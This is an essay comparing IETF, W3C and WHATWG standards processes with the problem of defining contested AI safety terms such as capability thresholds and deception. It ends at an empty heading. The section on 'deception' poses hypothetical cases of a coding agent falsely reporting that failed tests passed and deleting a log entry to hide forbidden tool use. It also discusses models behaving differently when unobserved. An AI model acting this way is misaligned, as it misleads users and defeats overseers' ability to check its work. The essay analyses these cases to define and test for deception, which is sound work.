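# Lessons from internet standards bodies for settling contested definitions in AI safety

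## The standards bodies and the AI terms in dispute

Several terms that AI safety depends on have no settled meaning. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety policy, and thereby a California law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. OpenAI had put the model in the policy's "High" category for cybersecurity. But it replied that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

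People who write technical standards argue over words too. If two companies read "maximum message length" differently, their products will not work together, so rival engineers have a practical reason to agree on one reading and write it down. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes standards for how computers exchange data over the internet. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes them for the web, the system of pages and applications that runs on the internet. A smaller body, the WHATWG, maintains the standard for HTML, the language of web pages.

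### Who takes part and who pays

The IETF dates from 1986 and grew out of the community around ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet. It has no members. Its working groups write specifications, each under a charter that fixes the group's scope. Anyone can join a group's mailing list, where all official business takes place. By the IETF's count, more than 7,000 people a year write a document, join a list discussion or attend one of its three annual meetings. They take part as individuals, even when an employer pays them to be there. Governments have no reserved seats or formal role, as Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) point out in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, a comparison of internet protocols with newer ones for AI agents.

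The IETF charges a fee only for meeting registration. The IETF Administration LLC (2026), the company that handles its money, budgeted for $14.0 million of revenue in 2026, about a third of it from meetings. The Internet Society, a non-profit, supplies the largest share of the rest. It has promised $47.1 million over 2024 to 2029, according to the IETF (2024). Its cash contribution for 2025 was $7.3 million, just over half of that year's budgeted revenue.

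The W3C's members are organisations that pay annual dues. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded the consortium in 1994. Four host institutions carried its legal responsibilities for 28 years, until it became a legal entity of its own in January 2023. W3C's *Who we are* reports 335 members and a staff of about 50, whose salaries come mostly from members' dues. The dues vary with an organisation's revenue, type and country. W3C's *Membership Fees* gives these examples for April 2026: $1,905 a year for a small company in India, $7,900 for an American non-profit, and €59,500 for a large company in France.

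Only members, staff and invited experts can join the W3C's working groups, though anyone can join its less formal community groups. Large firms send the most people. In *Who shapes Web standards?*, Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025) counted representatives in mid-2024 and found that 20 of 397 organisations supplied half the people in the W3C's chartered groups. Google had 693 people across all the W3C's groups, far more than any other organisation. Representation was much more even in the community groups. They suggest that the membership fee may explain the difference, but they did not test this.

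The WHATWG started in 2004 and ran without formal governance until 2017. It has no membership or fees, and contributors sign an agreement to license any relevant patents free of charge. Each standard has an editor, who judges whether enough browser makers support a proposed feature to include it. Anyone who disagrees can appeal to a steering group made up of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) gives those companies the final say in all matters. To join the group, a company needs their unanimous consent and must develop and widely distribute one of the core browser engines (the software that turns code into a visible page). The same four companies still held the seats in 2026.

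None of these bodies can force anyone to adopt its standards. *The Nature of Internet Standards*, a series of essays by the engineer Mark Nottingham, describes voluntary adoption as critical to the internet's health. Companies adopt a protocol mainly because others have adopted it. A way of sending email, for example, becomes more useful as more people are able to receive it.

Official backing has not always overcome that pull. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the international telephone standards committee developed OSI, a rival set of protocols. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and DEC endorsed it. By the early 1990s many OSI committees were organising their work by email over TCP/IP, the protocols they meant to replace. A legislature can still make a voluntary standard compulsory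 by writing it into law.

### From draft to standard at the IETF

A recent document on Encrypted Client Hello shows the IETF's process. When a browser opens a secure connection, its first message ordinarily names the website in plain text, so anyone watching the network can see which site the user is visiting. The Encrypted Client Hello protocol hides that name.

It began as an Internet-Draft, as all IETF work does. Anyone may post a draft, but it has no standing as a standard and expires six months after its latest version. The engineer Eric Rescorla posted the first version, *Encrypted Server Name Indication for TLS 1.3* (2018), on 2 July. Later that month it found strong support at an IETF meeting in Montreal, and the chairs of the working group on Transport Layer Security, the protocol that secures most web traffic, asked the mailing list whether the group should adopt it. The group did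 so on 12 September.

More than six years of revision followed. An IETF working group decides on its text by rough consensus rather than by vote, so it must address every objection but need not accommodate it. When a group considers its draft finished, the whole IETF can comment during a last call, which usually runs for two weeks, according to the HTTP Working Group. The IESG issued its *Last Call* (2025) for Encrypted Client Hello on 20 February 2025, by which time the draft had reached version 23.

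The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists of the IETF's chair and the directors who manage its technical areas, has the power to approve standards. It approved version 25 on 9 July 2025. The notice of approval, the IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025), acknowledges a remaining worry that networks could easily filter out the protocol, and in some places already did. The IESG answered that work on an extension had begun and would not require changes to the document. It also named organisations and products that were already using draft versions, including Cloudflare, Google, Firefox and Chrome. The IETF calls such working implementations "running code" and treats them as evidence that a specification is usable.

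Editing and final checks took almost eight more months. On 3 March 2026 the specification came out as RFC 9849, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026), seven years and eight months after the first draft. RFC stands for "Request for Comments", a deliberately modest name that goes back to 1969. An RFC is permanent and keeps its number, but many RFCs are not standards; some only report an experiment or give information.

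RFC 9849 is a Proposed Standard, the lower of two grades. The higher grade, Internet Standard, is for stable specifications with several independent implementations and substantial experience in use, and many documents never reach it. Salz and Bradner (2026) set out these grades in *The Internet Standards Process*, a rewrite of the IETF's rules that was still an Internet-Draft in January 2026.

### From draft to standard at the W3C

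The W3C's stages have different names and involve its staff and members more directly. A working group publishes a series of working drafts, the first of which needs the staff's approval. When the group thinks the design is ready, it asks the staff to approve a candidate recommendation for companies to build and test. The finished standard is called a Recommendation. To reach it, the group must decide to advance, the staff must agree, and the Advisory Committee, which represents the member organisations, must review the text. According to *Process 2025* (Daoust, 2025), this review used to be a separate stage, the Proposed Recommendation. The members voted to drop that stage, and the W3C put the shorter route into effect on 18 August 2025 without changing the requirements (W3C, 2025).

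Web Authentication Level 3 took the new route. It is the latest version of the standard behind passkeys, which let people sign in with a cryptographic key on their own device instead of a password. Level 3 became a candidate on 13 January 2026, and the W3C required the group to show two browsers supporting the new features before the text could advance. The group published an updated candidate on 26 May, and the staff proposed it to the members on 20 July in *Proposed Advancement of Web Authentication* (2026). It became a Recommendation on 25 August, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026).

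The WHATWG has no equivalent of that last step. It publishes Living Standards, which their editors keep changing. WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* tells developers to use the current text and says the periodic snapshots are for patent lawyers.

### The AI terms

The first disputed term is "capability threshold", the level of dangerous ability in a model at which a company's policy or a law requires further action. One example is the point at which a model could give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. Most people would agree that such a point exists, but they may disagree on how much help is "real", or on whether to compare the model with a search engine, a textbook or a patient expert.

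An evaluation protocol is the full procedure for testing whether a model has crossed a threshold: the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the scoring and the reporting. Small choices in the protocol can reverse a result, even when testers report honestly. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one who allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works will record a success about 89% of the time, since the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%.

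An alignment claim is a statement that a model has or lacks certain goals or dispositions, or that the risk from them is low. A simple example is "This model does not try to deceive its users." Whether that is true depends on what counts as trying, and on whether the claim covers every situation the model might encounter or only those tested.

How a company reads a threshold can determine whether it may release a model at once or has to build safeguards first or keep the model in-house. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, one reading of the policy left OpenAI free to release the model as it was, while the other put the company in breach of a legal duty. Alignment claims serve more as assurances to customers, governments and the public, who mostly cannot inspect a model themselves. When a developer announces that the risk is low, they need to know what the developer means by "low".

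### Who sets their meaning now

AI developers mostly define the disputed terms themselves. Each company has written its own safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the earliest of the three, introduced another scale in 2023. Each company also interprets its own framework and can amend it.

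Legislators have started to give these documents legal force, while letting companies define many of the terms. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The statute defines "catastrophic risk" roughly as the risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. But each developer decides the level of capability at which such a risk begins. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, so some alignment claims now have legal consequences too.

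The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has a similar division of labour. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which gave the Commission power to enforce those duties from 2 August 2026. Signatories with the most capable models must define their own measurable tiers of risk, in terms of what a model can do, and justify which tiers they accept.

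Governments also have institutes that test models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists five as of August 2024, in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments founded their institutes to do research and testing and gave them no power to block a release, so the institutes influence definitions mostly through the evaluation protocols they build.

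Independent evaluators have similar influence. METR, an American non-profit, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models will deceive the people overseeing them. Developers sometimes cite such results when they announce a model, which can bring an evaluator's working definition into general use.

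Formal standards bodies have played a smaller role so far. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, run a joint committee on AI that has published definitions of key AI concepts and gives national delegations equal votes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* found in 2024 that such work had mostly covered AI in general, with little on the most capable models, and that the committee's standards typically came up for revision only every five years. Protocols for AI agents have spread much faster. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside tools, in November 2024, and Bucknall and colleagues report that it now supports more than 170,000 tools. The protocol specifies how a model and a tool exchange messages but does not define what would make either of them dangerous.

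## Ways to define a disputed word

Two people who argue over whether a model is "dangerous" may be using the word in different senses. They may also agree on its meaning but disagree about how to test for it, or one of them may stand to lose something if others accept the label. A new definition can clear up confusion about what the word means. It helps less when people disagree about measurement, and it can worsen a conflict of interest by giving both sides a text to fight over.

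### Telling the disagreements apart

One way to identify the kind of disagreement is to ask both sides to describe the case without the disputed word, and see what they still disagree about. Suppose two engineers argue over whether a server is "down". One points out that it answers no requests, and the other that it is switched on and connected. If each accepts the other's description and they agree on what to do next, they disagreed only about usage. But suppose one engineer tested the server from inside the office, the other tested it from outside, and they got different results. If both want to know whether customers can reach the server but disagree about which test shows that, their dispute is about measurement.

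It also helps to ask whether people would still disagree if the label had no consequences, which can be done without accusing anyone of bad faith. Suppose the hosting contract gives the customer a refund for every hour the server is "down". The host and the customer may agree on every fact and every test and still argue over the word. If they would stop arguing once the refund clause was removed, the dispute was about money.

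Real disputes often involve usage, facts and interests at once. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, clearer wording could have settled in advance what OpenAI's policy required, which was a question of usage. But someone would still have had to measure how long the model can work alone, and OpenAI would still have had a stake in the answer.

### Leaving out law and motive

At the end of the 1990s, some engineers working on internet telephony asked whether the IETF should build wiretapping features into its standards. Makers of telephone equipment already did so, often because the law required it. IETF participants disagreed about whether governments had any right to wiretap, and national statutes were too imprecise to separate wiretapping from other technical activities. So the IETF (2000) wrote its own definition in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping*, also known as RFC 2804. Wiretapping occurs when information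 that one party sends to another across the internet also reaches a third party, and four conditions hold:

1. The sender does not know about the third party.
2. None of the recipients knows about the delivery to the third party.
3. The sender would normally expect only the recipients, or parties obliged to keep a confidence, to see the information.
4. The third party deliberately targets the transmission, because the sender or the recipient is of interest.

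Each condition excludes some cases. A supervisor who tells both callers that she is listening is not wiretapping, because condition 1 is not met. A recipient who forwards a private email is not wiretapping under condition 2. Monitoring a public newsgroup doesn't count either, because people who post there expect strangers to read it. Random monitoring of a large population fails condition 4, but it becomes wiretapping if someone then filters the results to extract information about a smaller group. The definition also covers the logs a company keeps of who contacted whom, since senders expect the company to keep them confidential.

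The IETF deliberately left out whether the tap is legal, whether it happens in real time, and whether its target is an email or a phone call. The third party's reasons do not matter either, so the definition covers both a detective and a blackmailer. But an engineer could not apply it by looking at network traffic alone, because conditions 1 to 3 concern what the people communicating know and expect, and condition 4 requires a deliberate choice of target.

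Using this definition, the IETF decided not to consider requirements for wiretapping when writing standards. It took no moral position, partly because its participants had no consensus on one. People who disagreed about police powers could still agree on what the IETF would refuse to do. The refusal did not stop companies from building the tools, and the IETF encouraged them to publish their designs so others could look for weaknesses. Cisco later published its method for lawful interception as an RFC. The IESG added a note referring readers to the wiretapping policy for why such designs are left to individual vendors.

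Condition 4 also left out surveillance aimed at nobody in particular. The IETF returned to this kind of surveillance in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency. Farrell and Tschofenig (2014) recorded the resulting consensus in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258). They described pervasive monitoring as widespread, often covert surveillance that gathers the content of communications or data about them, and that differs from other surveillance in being indiscriminate and very large in scale.

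In ordinary English, an attack is an aggressive act by an opponent. Farrell and Tschofenig used the word for any behaviour that subverts the intent of the people communicating, without their agreement. They left the attacker's motive out of the definition because governments, businesses and criminals can all use the same techniques, and a protocol cannot block the worst of these groups while letting the others through.

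Anyone who writes an IETF specification therefore needs a good answer if asked whether pervasive monitoring is relevant to it and how they took it into account. *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), a draft on the IETF's procedures, uses the position on pervasive monitoring as an example of a decision that no single working group can set aside.

Farrell and Tschofenig left the boundary of their definition to be settled later. They acknowledged that spam filtering and network management involve monitoring that might fit the definition and yet be beneficial, and they expected a balance to emerge from real cases. They used "attack" in a technical sense, but a title that calls surveillance an attack still sounds like a condemnation. The French engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2014), in *RFC 7258 : Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, called the document excellent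 and "100% political".

### A meaning for one document only

Farrell and Tschofenig changed the meaning of "attack" only within their own text, and the IETF defined wiretapping only for the purposes of one memo. Such a definition is easy to agree on because nobody has to change how they speak elsewhere. It settles how to read the document, but readers may start using the definition in other contexts.

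That seems to have happened to the word "glue" in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. To find example.com, a computer asks the servers for .com which name server is responsible for it. If the answer is ns.example.com, the computer is stuck, because it would have to contact that server to learn the server's address. The .com servers therefore also supply the address, in an extra record that engineers call glue.

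A later RFC used "glue" for any record in a zone's file that does not properly belong to the zone, including stray data. (A zone is a part of the directory managed as a unit.) In *DNS Terminology* (RFC 9499), Hoffman and Fujiwara (2024) infer from the context that this wider meaning was probably intended only for the RFC that introduced it. Some engineers now use it elsewhere, so readers have to work out which meaning the writer intended.

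### Rival senses side by side

By 2015, definitions of DNS terms were scattered across dozens of RFCs. *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman, Sullivan and Fujiwara, 2015; RFC 7719) collected many of them in a glossary, which was revised in 2019 (RFC 8499) and 2024 (RFC 9499). Work on the glossary showed that experts understood some of the terms quite differently, and even "the DNS" has no single consistent definition.

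When the rival senses of a term are easy to separate, labels can show which one a writer means. "QNAME" is short for the name in a query, but that name may be an alias. A computer might ask for www.example.com and learn that this is another name for host.example.net, which it then has to look up. Hoffman and Fujiwara found that one definition of QNAME meant the name in the question and another meant the name at the end of the chain of aliases. They called these "QNAME (original)" and "QNAME (final)", and added "QNAME (effective)" for any name looked up along the way.

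"Lame delegation" was much harder to define. A delegation is the entry that makes a name server responsible for a zone, and it is lame when the server does not do that job. The difficulty is deciding which failures count. The 2019 edition of *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman, 2019) quoted two early definitions without choosing between them. Both centred on a server that is listed for a zone but does not serve it.

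In 2023 the IETF's working group on DNS operations tried to settle the meaning of "lame delegation" on its mailing list. Its chairs offered two options. The glossary could keep the early definitions and add that there was no consensus, or it could adopt a short new one. The new definition called a delegation lame if one or more of the listed servers "answers non-authoritatively [or not at all]", where an authoritative answer is one from an official source for the zone. The square brackets were part of the proposal, so it left open whether a server that didn't answer counted.

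Donald Eastlake (2023), who had long worked with the DNS, said he had always heard the term used mainly for cases where the listed server did not exist, had no address, or had an address with no DNS server behind it. If a DNS server was there but could not answer authoritatively, he thought the lameness was "getting pretty mild". That mild case was close to the central case of the early definitions.

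Another participant, Paul Vixie, wrote that the term had an established meaning, which Wes Hardaker (2023) corrected to "meanings". Hardaker preferred a precise term for each fault, so that operators could learn from error messages what had gone wrong. Joe Abley (2023) replied to another sceptic that a definition is useful because the term is ambiguous. He asked what harm there would be in choosing one meaning if the ambiguity did not matter, and added that a new phrase might just leave the group with two terms to disagree about. Abley's argument is good if people then follow the chosen definition, but the IETF could not make them, and older documents would keep their older meanings.

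After about a week of this, Benno Overeinder (2023), in *WGLC rfc8499bis one week extension for lame delegation definition*, announced that neither option had consensus. In August the engineer Geoff Huston (2023), in *DNSOP at IETF 117*, reported that the draft was stuck both on the unclear conditions and on objections that the word "lame" was inappropriate. A better definition would not have resolved the objections to the word.

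The IETF's 2024 entry for "lame delegation" keeps the two early definitions and lists three other current uses: a server that does not answer DNS queries, a server at an unreachable address, and a server that responds with an error or a non-authoritative answer. It records that there is no consensus on the meaning, and advises readers to treat the term as historic and use specific terms instead. The IETF's AI Preferences group also dropped a term whose definition it could not settle.

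An entry like this helps someone who finds the term in an old document work out what the writer might have meant. It does not help much with a rule that uses the term. For example, a contract that imposed a fine for every lame delegation would still need one definition.

### Defining how binding a requirement is

Standards writers can also define how binding an instruction is without defining its subject. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (RFC 2119; Bradner, 1997) does this for a handful of words that many specifications now use. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, once the implementer has understood and weighed the consequences. MAY marks something optional.

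Even these definitions were ambiguous. Bradner had written that the key words were "often capitalized", which left readers unsure whether a lower-case "must" had the special meaning. His own advice on using the words has "must" in one sentence and "MUST" in the next. Twenty years later, Leiba (2017) clarified in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (RFC 8174) that the words have their special meanings only in capitals and are otherwise ordinary English. Leiba added that a sentence can set a requirement without using any of the key words, so a reader who finds no capitals still has to work out whether the text is binding.

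Key words set how strict a rule is, but they do not define the other words in it. "A server MUST reject malicious requests" allows no exceptions, yet two companies could obey it and reject quite different requests. SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, but someone must later judge whether a reason was good enough, and Bradner's definition does not specify who.

### Trying the techniques on "deception"

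Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software largely on its own, fixes a bug and runs the tests. One test fails, and the agent reads the failure in the log. It then tells the user that all the tests passed, and the user believes it. Did the agent deceive the user?

A behavioural definition could follow the pattern of the wiretapping conditions. A model deceives a user if its statement gives the user a false belief, information the model had in front of it showed the statement to be false, and the user, unlike a player in a bluffing game, had not agreed to be misled. By this definition, the agent deceived the user.

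Under a definition by intent, a model deceives if it makes a statement in order to make someone believe something the model takes to be false. Whether the false report was deceptive then depends on how it came about. The agent did not deceive anyone if it had learned from thousands of examples that reports on finished work end with "all tests passed" and produced the line mechanically, but it did if it wrote the line to get credit for finished work. The log and the report would look the same in both cases.

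An act can also meet the intent-based definition without meeting the behavioural one. Suppose an agent deletes a log entry to hide its use of a forbidden tool from its supervisor, but the supervisor has already seen a backup. Nobody formed a false belief, so the behavioural definition does not apply. Many people would still find this more worrying than the careless test report. Extending the behavioural definition to cover attempts is easy, but calling something an attempt means saying what the agent was trying to do, so the definition would then depend on intent.

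If a developer calls the false test report a bug and a critic calls it deception, they can try describing it without either word. Both will probably accept that the report contradicted the log. They may disagree about whether the agent would have written the same report if it had expected the user to read the log, and an experiment could help answer that question. If the developer has promised to tell its customers about every case of deception, it also has an interest in calling this one a bug.

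If the developer stipulated a meaning for "deception", readers of its report could interpret a figure such as deception in 2% of sessions. But they could not compare it with a rival's figure based on another definition, and journalists might repeat the number without the definition.

Labels like those for QNAME would split "deception" into "deception (behavioural)" and "deception (intentional)". A developer that reported finding no deception would then have to specify which kind it had looked for. A policy that required action after any deception would still have to specify one or both kinds.

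Two developers could adopt the rule "The model MUST NOT deceive users" and mean different things by "deceive," despite its strict key word. "The model MUST NOT report that a test passed when the log shows that it failed" is much easier to check. This rule avoids the disputed word, as the DNS glossary advises for lame delegations, but it covers only one kind of falsehood.

A critic could object that a definition without motive misses the reason people worry about deceptive AI. A careless model can make false reports anywhere, so spot checks should show roughly how often it does. A model that misleads people to reach a goal may do so mainly where it expects nobody to check, so its good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Farrell and Tschofenig could ignore motive because the same technical defences work against every eavesdropper, but the right remedy for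 an AI model's false reports may depend on their cause.

The best reply, I think, is that intent leaves traces across many situations, even when a single report does not reveal it.

A tester can give the agent the same task twice, telling it once that the user will read the log and once that nobody will. The tester can also change whether a false report benefits the agent. If false reports appear mainly when they would benefit the agent and go unnoticed, that suggests a goal, whereas a constant rate across all conditions makes carelessness more likely. A definition that included such a test would be an operational definition, which fixes a term's meaning by a procedure for checking whether the term applies.

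Nottingham and Resnick take a similar approach to people who obstruct a working group. They note that bad faith can rarely be proved, and that it is unfair to treat a sincere objector as insincere. So they want chairs to look at conduct, such as whether the objector engages with the group's answers.

The reply does not capture everything people mean by intent. A model that recognised the experiment might report honestly under both conditions, and a pattern across many sessions cannot show whether a particular false report was deliberate. A false report misleads the user either way, so intent hardly affects the decision to correct it. Intent matters much more when deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised, which requires evidence about why the model makes false reports as well as a count of them.

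## Rough consensus: when a group counts as having agreed

In the argument over "lame delegation", the chairs announced that neither definition had consensus. They did not count votes, because the IETF has no members and so no way to decide who could vote, and a company could try to win by quickly signing up a hundred employees to the mailing list.

David Clark, one of the internet's early engineers, summed up the IETF's attitude in a 1992 talk: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." He favored rough consensus and running code instead. RFC 2418, the IETF's 1998 guidelines for working groups, sets the formal rule that the "dominant view" of the group prevails. Agreement by 51% of the group is too little, and 99% is "better than rough". The chair decides whether a level of agreement between those figures counts as rough consensus.

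*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) defines rough consensus more exactly. A group has it when a proposal has real support and the group has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. Accommodating an objection means changing the proposal to satisfy the objector. Addressing it means understanding and considering it, then either answering it or concluding that it is not serious enough to stop the work. Nobody has to think the result is the best one available. But if nobody objects to a design because nobody cares about it, the group has no consensus to adopt it.

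### One dispute under six rules

Suppose twenty engineers are choosing a format for messages. Seventeen support a proposal, two say nothing, and one objects that it will run slowly on cheap phones. The others discuss the objection and agree that it will, but conclude that every alternative would be worse, which does not persuade the objector.

The proposal passes a majority vote by 17 to 1, and it would have passed without the discussion. It fails under unanimity because one person objected. The W3C's process rules (2023) define unanimity as active support from everyone, so under those rules it would fail even without the objector, because two people were silent.

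The W3C's ordinary test is consensus, which requires support from a substantial number of people and "no sustained objection from anybody". Silence counts as abstention and doesn't prevent consensus, but one person who keeps objecting does, and the W3C calls this dissent. A chair who thinks the group has duly considered the objection can still record a decision. So the W3C and the IETF might both adopt the message format, but only the IETF would say that the group had reached consensus.

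Governments have their own definitions, partly because they buy products built to these standards. Circular A-119, from the US Office of Management and Budget, tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The 2016 revision defines consensus as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", with fair and open consideration of objections. The message format would meet this definition, but the body that wrote it would also have to offer an appeals process and prevent any single interest from dominating its decisions.

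The European Union's Regulation 1025/2012 sets conditions for recognising computing and communications specifications from outside the official standards organisations. Under the regulation, consensus means the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues "by any important part of the concerned interests", so it matters whom an objector represents. There is probably consensus if the lone engineer speaks only for herself, but there may not be if she speaks for the makers of cheap phones.

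Under rough consensus, it would make no difference whom she spoke for. The chair would ask whether the group had weighed the slow phones against the faults of the alternatives, and it had. Nottingham and Resnick acknowledge that this is looser than ISO's definition, whose wording the EU regulation reproduces. The IETF can go ahead despite a well-founded objection that the objector still maintains. In their view, its legitimacy comes from its expertise and the success of its standards, and does not depend on representing everyone affected. That defence is weaker when a law makes a definition compulsory, because people can no longer reject a bad one by not adopting it.

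### Authority, support and objections

The August 2026 draft by Nottingham and Resnick contains a fuller procedure that would replace the passage on consensus in RFC 2418 (1998), but it is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted. They present it as a more careful description of what working groups already do. They would remove three parts of the RFC's passage as misleading: that the dominant view prevails, that a hum or a show of hands can determine consensus, and that any percentage can establish consensus or rule it out.

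Under the draft, a decision must fall within the group's authority, which normally means its charter. IETF-wide positions, such as the one on pervasive monitoring, still bind the group, but it can decide that one of them does not apply to its case. For example, it might conclude that its protocol will only run on networks where the IETF's advice on congestion is irrelevant. Nottingham and Resnick urge caution about such conclusions, because assumptions about where people will use a protocol have often been wrong.

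The proposal also needs substantial support among the people who engaged with the question, so that it can't pass just because few people were paying attention. More support than that does not cancel an objection. A chair may consider whether anyone is likely to implement the proposal, and working software is better evidence of that than a promise to write some.

Finally, the group must address every objection, which can happen in three ways:

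1. The group accommodates the objection by changing the proposal.
2. The objector withdraws it or declines to press it further.
3. The chair finds it irrelevant to whether the decision is a good one, or accepts that the problem is real but judges the alternatives to be worse.

If none of these happens, the objection stands and there is no rough consensus. The group can then revise the proposal, find another way to address the objection, or put off the decision. A chair who overrides an objection after a full discussion must give reasons. If the reason is that the alternatives are worse, the chair must say which alternatives the group considered. The chair does not have to explain overriding objections that are trivial, off-topic or already answered.

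The provision for objectors who decline to press their case is hard to reconcile with what Resnick wrote in 2014. He argued that people who still think a proposal is deeply flawed but have no energy left to argue have merely capitulated, and the group must still answer their objection. Trading is worse, because if two people each agree to stop criticising the other's proposal, the group ends up with two unanswered objections. Under the 2026 draft, once people have disagreed, the chair cannot take their silence as assent and must ask whether they can live with the outcome. This is only a partial safeguard, since a tired objector may say yes.

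After a group has recorded its consensus, only new information can reopen the question. This includes a change in the circumstances behind the decision, but not the arrival of someone who missed the discussion. The W3C is more lenient and lets chairs reopen a decision after comments from people who could not attend a meeting, or who attended and chose not to speak.

A call for consensus can also fail, as the last call in the IETF's AI Preferences group did. The chair may then try again, perhaps because the proposal has changed or a heated discussion needed a pause. But repeating the call until the objectors give up does not establish consensus.

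Nottingham and Resnick would leave some decisions out of this process, including the names of protocol elements. They would usually let editors choose names after consulting people, because arguments over names can become heated without being worth a group's time. Choosing a name is different from deciding what it covers. Whether an AI company calls its top level of risk "High" or "Critical" is mostly a matter of naming, but deciding which models belong in that level would need consensus because it determines what the company has to do. Naming and defining are sometimes hard to separate, as the objections to the word "lame" showed.

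### Humming and head counts

At IETF meetings, chairs sometimes gauge opinion by asking people to hum for or against a proposal. Resnick explains that the hum is meant to help the chair decide where to start the discussion. If one option gets a much stronger hum, the chair can ask its opponents what is wrong with it. If their answer reveals a flaw that everyone recognises at once, the group can turn to the other option. If the hum is evenly split, it doesn't matter where the discussion starts, and some groups have tossed a coin to decide.

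A show of hands would provide the same information as humming and would also let the chair see whom to question, but people may think they are voting. Humming has problems too, because some people hum louder than others, the order and wording of the questions can change the result, and a loud hum in favour may discourage someone with a serious concern from raising it. The group is supposed to make its final decisions on the mailing list, not by humming.

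To show why a head count cannot establish rough consensus, Resnick describes two invented cases. In one, nearly all of the more than one hundred active participants in a working group want to go ahead with a protocol. A few object that it will congest the network because it cannot slow down when traffic builds up, and nobody answers them. When the chair issues a last call, a hundred people reply that the document is ready. There is still no rough consensus, because the group has ignored the objection. If the group had discussed the congestion problem and found good reason to accept it, the same objectors could not have held up the document.

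The other case involves about half a dozen active experts. One of them wants to replace a well-known algorithm with a more elegant one that works especially well on that person's hardware. The rest reply that the existing algorithm is well understood, widely used, and good enough even on that hardware, and that a new one would add risk. The objector then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to write to the list supporting the new algorithm. The chair asks each of them for more information, and none replies. The chair can then declare rough consensus for the existing algorithm, even though about five people support it and a hundred oppose it.

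Resnick concedes that this second decision is probably the hardest a chair could face, and that a group this dysfunctional would put the whole idea of rough consensus at risk. His example is easier because the people the objector recruits are from sales and marketing and have nothing to add. But he would apply the same principle to a hundred experienced engineers if they had no informed response to the group's answer. A chair who overruled that many competent people would need to be very sure of having understood them.

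IETF chairs are also supposed to ignore whom a participant works for. The W3C instead expects its chairs to know which participants share an employer and to weigh their input accordingly. If a W3C group resorts to a vote on a substantive issue, each organisation gets at most one vote. So when many participants come from one company, a W3C chair can discount their input for that reason, while an IETF chair has to show that they have no good argument.

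### Challenging the decision

Someone who thinks an IETF chair has made the wrong call can appeal. Under RFC 2026, the dispute goes from the chair to the area director, then to the IESG, and then to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee. According to Resnick, a technical error is always a valid ground for appeal. People are currently contesting a consensus call on post-quantum encryption, for example.

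At the W3C, anyone can file a Formal Objection, including people who don't belong to a member organisation. The objector must identify the decision and explain what is wrong with it, and should suggest changes that would resolve the problem. A specification cannot advance to its next stage while a Formal Objection to it is unresolved.

W3C staff first try to find a solution that everyone accepts. If they cannot find one, they have 90 days from the filing to start forming a Council, which should convene within another 45 days. The Council consists of the W3C's Advisory Board and its Technical Architecture Group, except for anyone who gives up their seat or whom the other potential members vote to exclude. It aims for unanimity but can decide by simple majority. Its discussions are confidential, but it must publish its reasons, any minority opinions and the names of those who took part, without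 revealing who took which side.

The objector has to persuade the Council. The W3C's guide to the process warns that someone who writes only that a proposal is "bad for privacy" should not expect the Council to do the research. If the Council upholds the objection, the original decision no longer stands, but the Council cannot write a replacement. If it overrules the objection, it can still tell the group to look into a legitimate concern later. Representatives of the member organisations can appeal the Council's decision.

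The W3C's index of completed cases lists ten under the formal procedure. Councils overruled the objections in five and upheld one, which opposed declaring obsolete the Vibration API, a way for web pages to make a phone vibrate. In three others, the potential Council members unanimously accepted the staff's recommendation without a full Council. They delegated the remaining case to the W3C's chief executive. The staff try to settle objections before a Council meets, and the strongest ones may never reach one, so a low success rate does not show that the Councils are biased.

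The procedure can be slow. The W3C posted an objection to its proposed statement of privacy principles on 12 September 2024, and Le Hégaret (2025) announced eight months later that the Council had overruled it. Half of the ten cases concerned working group charters. In August 2025 the W3C added a stage for discussing draft charters, partly so that people could settle such disagreements before they became Formal Objections.

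### How groups settle, and how they get stuck

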